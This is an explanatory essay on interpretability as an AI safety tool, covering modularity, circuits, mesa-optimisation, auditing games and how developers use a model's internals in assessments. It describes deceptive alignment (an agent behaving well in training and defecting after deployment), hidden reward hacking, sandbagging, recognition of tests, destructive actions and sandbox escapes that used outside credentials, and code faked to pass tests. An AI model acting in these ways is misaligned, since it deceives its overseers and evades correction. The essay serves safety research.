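| Very simple, such as a linear formula | Clear | Each coefficient has a direct meaning |
| Larger, but still weak | Muddled | The model has no room for full concepts and relies on confused ones |
| Stronger, up to about human level | Clear again | The model can represent the concepts people use |
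| Beyond human level | Falling | The concepts are still crisp, but alien to people |

As evidence for the upward part of the curve, Hubinger reports that Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. This compares only two image classifiers, so the rest of the curve was a guess. If the curve is right, networks would be easiest to read at about the time AI reaches human level, when CHAI's problem of control becomes urgent. Hubinger thought the final fall might not happen if the people reading the network had AI systems to help them.

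### Looking for modules in the weights

Code is easier to read when its parts interact only a little. Filan and others at CHAI tested whether trained networks have such parts in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which appeared in March 2020. Their method has four steps:

1. Treat the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection between neurons in neighbouring layers is a line whose weight is the size of the network's weight, ignoring its sign.
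2. Split the graph into groups by spectral clustering. The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to place strongly connected neurons near each other, and then groups neighbours together. Finding the best possible split would take far too long.
3. Score the split by its normalised cut, or n-cut.
4. Shuffle the weights within each layer, and split and score the shuffled network in the same way. The team did this 320 times.

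For groups X₁ to Xₖ, the score is

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the lines that leave group i. vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the weights of all the lines at each neuron in the group, so lines inside the group count twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means the groups are strongly connected inside and weakly connected to each other.

In a chain of four neurons, a–b–c–d, with connection weights of 5, 1 and 5, the total weights at a, b, c and d are 5, 6, 6 and 5.

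| Split | Weight between the groups | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 1 | 1/11 + 1/11 = 0.18 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 10 | 10/10 + 10/12 = 1.83 |

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's weight that leaves the group. This is 9% for the first split and 92% for the second.

The team trained small, fully connected networks on datasets of small images and pruned them by setting the least important weights to zero. After training and pruning, the networks were more modular than untrained ones, and often significantly more modular than their own shuffled versions. The comparison with shuffled versions matters because a few large weights among many small ones can produce groups by chance. Pruning does not guarantee modules, since some graphs with very few lines are still hard to split.

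Networks trained with dropout were much more modular. This may seem surprising, because switching off random neurons encourages spare copies of the same calculation in different parts of a network.

The team also trained networks on random noise with random labels. Networks that could memorise the labels were as modular as those trained on handwritten digits, while the rest were not especially modular. This suggests that modules form as a network learns, even if what it learns is meaningless.

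However, the modules were far from separate, and the team described the networks as still rather monolithic. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, reports n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained fully connected networks divided into 12 groups, which means that about 86% of an average group's weight went to other groups. In some small convolutional networks, training lowered the n-cut from about 11 to about 8, which still left about two thirds of the weight going to other groups.

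The follow-up also showed that the result depended on the type of network:

| Networks | More modular than their shuffled versions? |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, small images | Typically, if trained with dropout or pruning |
| Small convolutional, small images | Mixed, and pruning did not help |
| Medium convolutional, small photographs | Typically not, except when pruned after training with dropout |
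| Six large ImageNet classifiers | Yes, more than 99 of 100 shuffled versions |

Filan and colleagues tested whether modules form because a task can be divided between them. Each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. For comparison, other networks were given the same digit twice and only had to identify it. Networks trained on sums were more modular relative to their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were no lower, so the test only partly supports this explanation.

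The follow-up also tested the idea in Filan's reply to Wei Dai. A graph is easy to split when certain eigenvalues of its matrix are low. These eigenvalues have gradients, so training can lower them as part of the loss. In a small network that classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, this produced clearer groups with little drop in accuracy. The calculation takes a lot of compute for large networks, so the team also tried starting training from weights that already formed groups, which takes less compute.

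A well-separated group of neurons may not have a function that a person could name. Casper, Hod and colleagues reported in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that groups in image classifiers were often specialised as well as separate. But even if a network split perfectly into groups, someone would still have to work out what each group computes.

### Circuits

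In the same month as CHAI's first modularity paper, Olah's team published an example of such reading. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks:

- Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions in activation space, and often to single neurons.
- The weights that connect features form circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
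- Similar features and circuits form in different networks. The team called this universality.

The team called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, and the third was badly wrong.

Their clearest example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each detector responds to a curved edge with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. The detectors get most of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer.

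A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each simple detector to each full one, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore checks, at each point along the curve, whether the edge bends the right way. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the full detector.

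Suppose five weights along the curve are 0.4 each. An image with the right curve activates the matching simple detectors at all five points with a strength of 1, so the full detector receives 5 × 0.4 = 2. An image with the opposite curve activates the opposing detectors, whose weights are −0.4, so the full detector receives −2, which ReLU turns into 0.

Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence for this account. For example, they drew artificial curves, and they rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. In the most convincing check, they set all the weights by hand, following their understanding of the algorithm. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals, which would be unlikely if the team had misread the weights. The team could not rule out that curve detectors occasionally respond to something else, and did not understand the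 role of many smaller weights.

Deeper in the network, one circuit detects left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads along separate paths, which inhibit each other before merging into units that respond to both. Another circuit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Such polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read, because one weight between two neurons that each respond to five features stands for 25 possible connections.

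The team called its evidence for universality "anecdotal". Four image classifiers with different designs contained both curve detectors and detectors for places where fine detail meets a blurred background.

Circuits have the advantage that claims about them can be proved wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when a particular weight changes. But each circuit covers only a tiny part of the network, and the team admitted that it had studied only a small part of a single image classifier.

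### What would it cost?

Filan hoped that developers would use mechanistic transparency to keep dangerous systems from being deployed. In 2020 he discussed this plan with Rohin Shah, who thought the research was useful but expected it to require too many resources.

Shah said that despite years of training in computer science, he did not understand how a laptop works at a mechanistic level, even though people design laptops to be understandable and write good textbooks about them. Neural networks have neither advantage. Filan answered that no single person has to understand everything. The companies that make laptops understand the main parts and how they fit together, and that would be enough for a neural network too. Shah then said that his example was a poor one, because a trained network is more like a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had built one.

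The alternative is to build a network from small modules, understanding each module before using it in something larger. Shah thought developers who worked this way would fall behind those who trained everything at once. A compromise raised in the discussion was to train a moderately capable network all at once, work out what its modules do, and reuse them in a stronger network.

Shah also roughly compared the cost of training a network with the cost of trying to understand it. Training an ImageNet classifier cost about $50. Olah's team and others had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. Shah thought that including the cost of collecting data might reduce this ratio by a factor of ten. Filan expected later networks to be cheaper to read because researchers had learned what to look for.

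They disagreed most about how the cost would grow. Shah thought that in the best case, with neatly separated modules, the effort would grow in proportion to the size of the network. He considered faster growth more likely, because modules might be hard to recognise even when they exist. Filan pointed out that training costs also grow faster than size. He took two figures from research on language models, in which the loss falls as C^−0.05 with the cost of training C, and as N^−0.08 with the number of parameters N. Setting these equal gives

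C ∝ N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6

A network with ten times as many parameters would then cost about 40 times as much to train. If the effort of reading it grew only tenfold, that effort would fall to a quarter of its previous level relative to the cost of training. Filan concluded that the effort could grow somewhat faster than the network, but not exponentially. Shah found the estimate reasonable but doubted that the effort of reading would shrink relative to the cost of training.

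One of his reasons was that a simplified description of a module leaves something out, and as descriptions build on one another, an important problem can be missed. Even programmers who write every line themselves produce bugs. Filan suggested retraining each module to match its description better. He hoped that any remaining errors would be unrelated to each other, so that they would make the network slightly worse instead of catastrophically dangerous. Shah suggested going further and running the description in place of the module, though he guessed that this would not work very well because clean descriptions probably don't exist.

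Shah also worried about systems that use concepts people lack, especially in areas such as protein folding, where AI might overtake people early. Filan agreed that such systems would be harder to interpret. He was more hopeful about planning, which he thought was more likely than image recognition to follow a crisp algorithm. The Sokoban agent is one example that supports his view.

### Running the description instead of the network

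Anthropic later tried something close to Shah's suggestion on language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of a transformer. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and ordinary layers of units. The transcoder replaces the ordinary layers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations, a transcoder imitates the calculation that produces them, using only a few active features at a time. Each feature can contribute to the output of every later layer.

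When the team replaced the original layers of an 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Shah had guessed that this kind of replacement would not work very well, and the result supports his guess. It also falls well short of Filan's standard that the reconstruction should be good enough to deploy.

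To study a single prompt, the team adds the remaining differences back as unexplained "error" terms, so that the output matches exactly. It then draws an attribution graph. The points are active features, and the lines show how much each feature contributes to later ones. A contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and the contributions to a feature sum to its total input.

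In one example, the prompt names an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and begins its abbreviation with "N". The model completes it with "DAG". In the graph, a separate path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter, then to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" appears to have little influence. The team suspects it acts by directing the model's attention, which the method does not explain.

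A full graph can have millions of lines, even for a short prompt. The team typically removes about nine tenths of the points, which lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines can still remain. To check a graph, the researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that they generally did, with some deviations. Others have since reported that transcoders tend to skip steps in the middle layers, because a shorter path uses fewer active features and so incurs a smaller penalty.

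The method works on large models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how a group that also included researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicated and extended the work.

But each graph describes only one prompt. It explains a single decision in much more detail than a saliency map does, without giving the general algorithm that Filan wanted. Ameisen's team also tried to read the transcoder's weights directly, which would cover every prompt. The weights were often harder to interpret because unrelated features interfere with each other, although the team managed to explain how the model adds small numbers.

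### Reverse engineering in 2025 and 2026

Filan's goal is still a common definition of the field. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as specifying a network's computation as explicitly as pseudocode would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, concluded that the methods needed conceptual and practical improvements before they could deliver most of the hoped-for benefits.

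Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering in 2025. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that near-complete understanding still felt far out of reach. The team gave several reasons:

- Networks spread features across layers as well as across neurons.
- Dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away.
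- When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part did.
- Modern models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so their behaviour no longer comes from one pass through the network.

The first three are concrete versions of Shah's leaky abstractions.

The team also argued that partial understanding can be enough. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of bad behaviour in existing safety tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations related to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than sparse autoencoder features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda used the case to argue for choosing methods by how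 well they solve such problems.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working. He also pointed to progress since 2022, when researchers studied how a small language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's models with mostly zero weights perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the circuit in a day.

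This supports Filan's view that training can make networks readable. But the comparison is between different models, and neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than the ones in these circuits. Gao also wrote that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise. The first person to reply to his essay said that no one could fully understand a model, because it contains too much detail about the world to hold in mind.

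Other researchers are looking for better ways to divide a network into parts. In episode 41 of AXRP (2025), his podcast about AI safety research, Filan interviewed Lee Sharkey about a method that splits up a network's parameters instead of its activations. Sharkey said he turned to it after noticing conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) supports both sides of the dispute over how much work it takes to read a network. It cites earlier evidence that circuits in larger models need more components even when the algorithm is the same, which makes large models harder to read. But if a large and a small model use the same algorithm, researchers only need to read the small one.

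Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm, even when the algorithm is unknown. They alter parts of one model that don't affect the task, which produces many variants that work the same way. They then check whether the second model's activations resemble the variants' activations as closely as the variants' activations resemble each other. A score near 1 suggests both models use the same algorithm.

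They first tried the test on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All were at least 96% accurate, but some sorted the list and others looked for duplicates. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and looking for duplicates, so the test detected a difference that accuracy didn't show.

On the sentence about John and Mary, they compared models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters could therefore stand in for the one with 2.8 billion, at least on this task. The low score between families means that they had learned different algorithms for the same simple task, which counts against the strongest form of universality.

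The shortcut needs a small model that somebody can read, but even small models can be hard to read. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, described a set of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each as still uninterpreted.

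## How was interpretability meant to keep AI in line with human preferences?

A readable network protects people only if someone looks inside, notices a problem and acts on it. In 2019 and 2020 a few researchers described how they expected that to happen, and later work has tested some of their assumptions.

### Four uses for a look inside

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger listed four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance. The list gives Olah's views as Hubinger understood and worded them.

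| Route | What people would do | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Inspect a trained model before release, and retrain if it has learned something dangerous | The tools catch the problem reliably, and the model is not working to fool them |
| Deliberate design | Find out why models succeed or fail, then build better ones on purpose | Understanding produces better models than trial and error or automated search |
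| Feedback on the process | Reward good reasoning during training, as well as good answers | The tools show the real reasoning, and the model does not merely learn to look good on them |
| Microscope AI | Train a model only to predict, study what it has learned, and leave the acting to people | People can extract the knowledge, and can afford to do without AI that acts |

Olah compared an audit to a mulligan, the second try that golfers sometimes allow after a bad shot. For example, if an audit of Shah's apple-buying assistant showed that the purchase depended on a company's profit, the developers could discard the model and train another. Olah wanted checks throughout development, so that developers would find faults well before release.

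Deliberate design would change how people build models. Most researchers in 2019 tried many techniques and kept whatever raised the score on a benchmark. Olah compared this to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has only seen that method may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after watching an engineer analyse a structure, they would notice if the analysis was missing. He had founded *Distill* partly so that researchers could earn academic credit for explaining models. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already had experience tracing circuits in living things.

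Giving a model feedback on its process is like asking students to show their work. This feedback matters most when a flaw rarely affects the answers people see during training. For example, a hiring model might pick good candidates for a bad reason, and people who graded only its choices would keep rewarding it. Olah's team was also working on "model diffing", a systematic comparison of two models in terms of concepts instead of weights. An overseer could use it to track what changes during training.

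Olah used Google Translate as an example to explain microscope AI. Google Translate normally outputs translations, but a microscope would give people access to everything the program had learned about language. People would still make every decision, so they wouldn't have to trust the model to make any. Olah generally doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents and was betting mainly on the other routes, but he thought microscopes might suffice for a while if the leading group of developers had a long lead.

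Google DeepMind researchers, including Been Kim, later tested the idea on a small scale in chess. In 2023 they searched the activations of AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing itself, for concepts missing from human play. They kept the concepts that another network could learn and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions, but four players are too few to show how well this works in general. Chess is also an easy case because the grandmasters could compare their answers with the program's moves, while economic policy has no comparable set of answers to check against.

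### When training produces a second optimiser

The condition that a model must not be trying to fool the tools comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019). The paper examines what happens if training produces a mesa-optimiser, a model that is itself an optimiser.

By their definition, an optimiser searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designers did the searching. Whether a network is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, which its behaviour may not reveal.

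Training selects a network by one objective, but the network may end up searching by another. Evolution is a rough analogy. It selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes, yet it produced people, who plan and search but mostly want other things, such as food and company, and sometimes decide not to have children.

One example is an agent that earns 1 point for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that aims for red things scores as well as one that aims for doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of a door.

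Hubinger and colleagues divided alignment into outer alignment, where the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment, where the model's own objective matches the training objective. CHAI's assistance game is a proposal for outer alignment. Even if engineers specified exactly the right game and trained a network on it, the network could still pursue something else that happened to score well.

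There were two reasons to expect a trained network to pursue a substitute for the intended objective. First, a substitute often takes less computation to pursue. A child who dislikes pain simply avoids stubbing a toe, but one who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Second, more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so some of the wrong ones will probably be simpler.

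All this was theory in 2019, though Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent later provided a harmless example.

### What good behaviour in training can prove

Even without any deception, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step, and every value of that probability is equally likely at the outset. After m steps without an incident, the chance of at least one incident in the next n steps is

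n / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean steps in training, the chance is about 0.1% over a thousand steps in use and about 50% over a million. The calculation also assumes that use resembles training.

A mesa-optimiser could break that assumption deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment and illustrated it with an agent on a small grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The agent knows the training objective. It also knows that it will have two training episodes and then three after deployment, and that going to B during training would change its objective to A.

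| What the agent does | Episodes ending at B |
|---|---|
| Goes to B in the first training episode | 1 |
| Goes to A in both training episodes, then to B | 3 |

Waiting is better for the agent's objective. An agent that had properly learned to reach A would also go to A in both training episodes, so the two agents would have identical training records. Telling the agents apart requires something beyond those records, such as examining the goal of each agent's search.

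The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend beyond the current round of training, the model must have some understanding of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The paper distinguishes whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and it gives reasons for doubt. Watching for a chance to defect takes computation that an honest model could spend on the task, and training might correct the objective before the model understands enough to hide it.

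Developers could try to make deployment look exactly like training, but then they could never give the model a truly new problem. Small clues, such as the date or how long the model has been running, would also remain. An agent that cannot tell the episodes apart can still choose its actions at random. If the agent in the grid goes to B with probability ½ each time, it reaches B on average ½ + ¼ + ¼ × 1.5 = 1.125 times, slightly more than if it always went there.

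### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger's preferred remedy built on an idea of Paul Christiano's. In adversarial training, a program called the adversary looks for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for each one. But the adversary can't produce some inputs in advance. Christiano's example is the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw the factors. It could check them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them to test the model.

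*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lets the adversary describe such a situation instead of producing it. A description, α, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates

P(α occurs in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α)

and training penalises the model when the adversary finds an α that makes this product large. If the overseer puts the chance of the factors turning up at 10%, and the chance that the model would then misbehave at 50%, the product is 5%.

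Nobody can measure the second probability by running the model, because nobody has the input. The overseer, in Hubinger's plan a person or system working with the model's own help, has to look inside. He thought it would be useful to learn several things there:

- what the model knows about the world, including knowledge that does not show in its outputs;
- which conditions its decisions depend on;
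- what it would do in situations that nobody can construct;
- what its internal search is for, if it has one.

The tools of 2019 fell well short of this. For instance, attribution gives no score to a trigger absent from the input. Hubinger cited the Activation Atlas as early work on extracting a model's knowledge, but did not know whether such techniques would scale.

The overseer starts out doubtful, so an opaque model fails by default. This makes it harder to approve a bad model by mistake, but the approach then needs a capable model that behaves acceptably and is transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it does. Hubinger considered this condition the most critical. He wrote that the approach has little chance of working if no method can make a model that transparent without ruining its performance.

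Frequent checks could make oversight easier, because an overseer might catch a model before it becomes able to deceive anyone. Hubinger suggested using an older, trusted version of the model to inspect newer ones. If a fault appeared, the overseer could find where it began by repeatedly halving the range of saved versions, then retrain from just before that point. With 1,000 saved versions, the search would take about ten checks.

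Shah covered the proposal in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020. He thought solving this one problem would be very valuable, because developers who could find the situations in which a system might turn against them would presumably not deploy it.

### A filter on deployment

Daniel Filan built his case for interpretability on the same presumption. As he set it out in 2020, the argument has roughly four steps:

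1. Success in training is not enough, because nobody can simulate everything a powerful system will meet, including the ways people will change their behaviour in response to it.
2. With good enough tools, developers could tell in advance whether a system is able to cause human extinction and whether it might try.
3. Such a catastrophe would harm the developers too.
4. Developers who can check at a manageable cost will therefore do so, and will hold back a system that fails.

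The plan is attractive partly because it hardly depends on how anyone builds a safe system, as long as the system resembles a modern neural network. Only the developers need to understand the system. Filan was not mainly concerned with groups that intend harm, or with harm from several systems interacting. He thought developers would need a theory that defines things like beliefs and preferences by a network's structure, so that they could find them before running the network.

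Shah objected to the cost and also found several other safeguards more plausible. These included laws against building powerful AI, greater caution among researchers, tests for known problems, systems with no reason to cause a catastrophe, and methods that give AI the right goals from the start.

Filan asked how such expensive tools could help with any of those. Shah replied that a law might ban models above a certain size unless their developers could explain them. Researchers could also train a fairly weak model that they expected to be deceptive, then point to the deception in its internals, which would be harder to dismiss as an odd bug. Testing small models would keep the cost down. Filan accepted most of this but not the law, since lawmakers would have little reason to choose a rule that relied on barely working tools.

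### Checking a machine that defers

CHAI's main strategy is to design machines that are uncertain about human preferences, which gives them an incentive to let people switch them off. If this works, safety does not depend on someone inspecting a system and finding the fault in time.

According to Shah's review, the range of possible human preferences the machine considers must include the true ones, and the machine must interpret human behaviour correctly.

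In a neural network, training must also have produced the uncertainty and the deference, and interpretability could help check whether it did. Suppose three networks all wait for a person's decision in the off-switch game, and researchers could find each network's internal estimate of the action's value and edit it so that the action looked certain to be good.

| Why the network waits | What it should do after the edit |
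|---|---|
| It is unsure whether the person wants the action | Lose its reason to wait |
| Training rewarded waiting, whatever the action | Keep waiting |
| It has another goal and waits while people can still retrain it | Keep waiting until the threat is gone |

The edit would identify the first network, but telling the other two apart would take further tests. Bush and colleagues did this kind of experiment on a Sokoban agent's plans. It is possible only after someone has located the estimate.

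Behaviour is an especially poor guide to a machine's objective here, because deferring to people's preferences differs from obeying their instructions. Russell cites CHAI research showing that the best assistant is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. A partly self-driving car, for example, sometimes prevents its driver from overriding it. A machine that ignores an instruction may have correctly understood that the person wants something else, or it may have the wrong objective.

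Shah thought corrigibility might be easier to verify than good values. Corrigible behaviors, such as asking when unsure, not deceiving people and shutting down on request, mean much the same in a hospital as in a factory. He added that describing corrigibility in terms of a network's mechanisms would make it easier to rule out incorrigibility, but researchers had not yet found such a description.

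Interpretability cannot supply the preferences. Suppose a woman who says she wants to lose weight eats cake every night. She may value cake more than she admits, or she may be making a mistake she would like help avoiding. Her behaviour fits both explanations. An inspector might be able to tell from a network's weights which explanation it uses, but not which is true, and the woman may not know either. If the designers left something people care about out of the possibilities the network can consider, even a perfect reading of the network would show an incomplete set of preferences.

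### The auditing game

All these plans need tools that find faults reliably. Olah's team at OpenAI measured this with the auditing game. One researcher altered a trained network, perhaps so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher received only the altered network and had to work out the change with interpretability tools, without looking at the images it misclassified.

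That restriction makes the game a better model of the real problem, since nobody wants to wait for a dangerous system to make errors. It also makes the game hard, because a photograph of a dog alone would produce a normal answer and probably a normal saliency map. The auditor has to find the rule that connects the two animals.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues played a version of the game with a language model. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend. The researchers had also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but the result alone does not show how much examining the model's internals helped them.

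*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging) and gave others harmless quirks to confuse the auditors, who could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Probes on the models' activations gave better evidence than transcripts, but the quirks caused false positives. Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, because training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden abilities.

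Games with human auditors are expensive, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in discussions of policy. They taught some models the behaviour through sample conversations and others through documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

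The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if one of the guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
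| A helper writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Of these tools, only the shift towards honesty used the model's internals. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. Across all five internal tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools than with chat alone.

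Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation. It found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the helper methods reached 15 of 16.

The auditing agent was part of the problem. Some models wrote code that contained only the expected test answers and presented it as a complete solution. The autoencoder found features for the programming-contest format, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow this gap.

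A larger doubt is that researchers implanted the hidden behaviours through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops over the whole of training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones.

### Internal evidence in safety assessments

By 2026 Anthropic was using such tools on models it planned to release. In February, it experimented with three of them in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6: sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The assessment also covered experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, and Anthropic's version of model diffing, the comparison Olah's team had been working on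 in 2019.

Evidence from a model's internals was most informative when its written reasoning left something out. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes representations of rule-breaking and concealment that were active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

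A concept can be active without causing the action, so these findings do not show that the model planned to deceive. The Mythos Preview assessment found no coherent misaligned goals.

That assessment also included something close to Filan's filter. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before making Mythos Preview available in its own agentic tools, and ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic found a fault in Mythos 5 and released the model anyway. The fault was far from the extinction risk Filan had in mind, but the decision to release shows a developer weighing internal evidence alongside other considerations instead of treating it as a veto.

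Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, treated analysis of the model's internals as a way to check the reliability of the alignment assessment. This is a narrower use than reading off a model's objective, because it helps people decide how far to trust the behavioural tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of behavioural evidence from a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The card also ranked Mythos 5.1 among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which gives overseers another reason to want evidence from the model's internals.

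Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The lower rate of misconduct could come from better aims, better recognition of tests, or both. To judge this, Anthropic uses interpretability research along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

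## What could go wrong if people relied on interpretability?

Developers such as Anthropic use what they find inside a model to judge how far to trust its good behaviour. If they also use those findings to repair the model, their tools may eventually stop detecting faults that the model still has. Rohin Shah described this danger in April 2019, and other critics have since questioned whether interpretability is a good plan for safety at all.

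### Repairing a system until it looks clean

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Shah imagined developers who repeatedly inspect a system, find that it makes decisions for the wrong reasons, and fix it. After enough rounds, they have in effect trained the system to have no failures that their tools can detect. Other failures probably remain, because the system started with so many. Shah said he would be pretty pessimistic about a system in which developers had found 10 or 20 errors using interpretability.

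Suppose a network has 100 faults and a tool can detect 70 of them. If each repair removes a fault for good, 70 repairs leave the 30 faults that the tool can't detect. But if each repair replaces a fault with a new one, and the developers continue until the tool finds nothing, the network still has 100 faults, none of which the tool can detect. The final inspection finds no faults in either case.

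The difference depends on whether we assume that a repair removes the cause of a fault or only changes its form. For example, a hiring model might use dates of birth to mark down older applicants. If the developers delete that field, the model may learn to estimate age from graduation years instead.

Most real repairs probably fall somewhere in between. Let r be the chance that a repair creates a new fault, and suppose the tool can see 70% of new faults too. The chance h that a visible fault ends up as a hidden one is then

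h = r(0.3 + 0.7h), which gives h = 0.3r / (1 − 0.7r)

| Chance that a repair creates a new fault | Average number of repairs | Hidden faults at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 30 |
| 50% | 108 | 46 |
| 90% | 189 | 81 |
| 100% | 233 | 100 |

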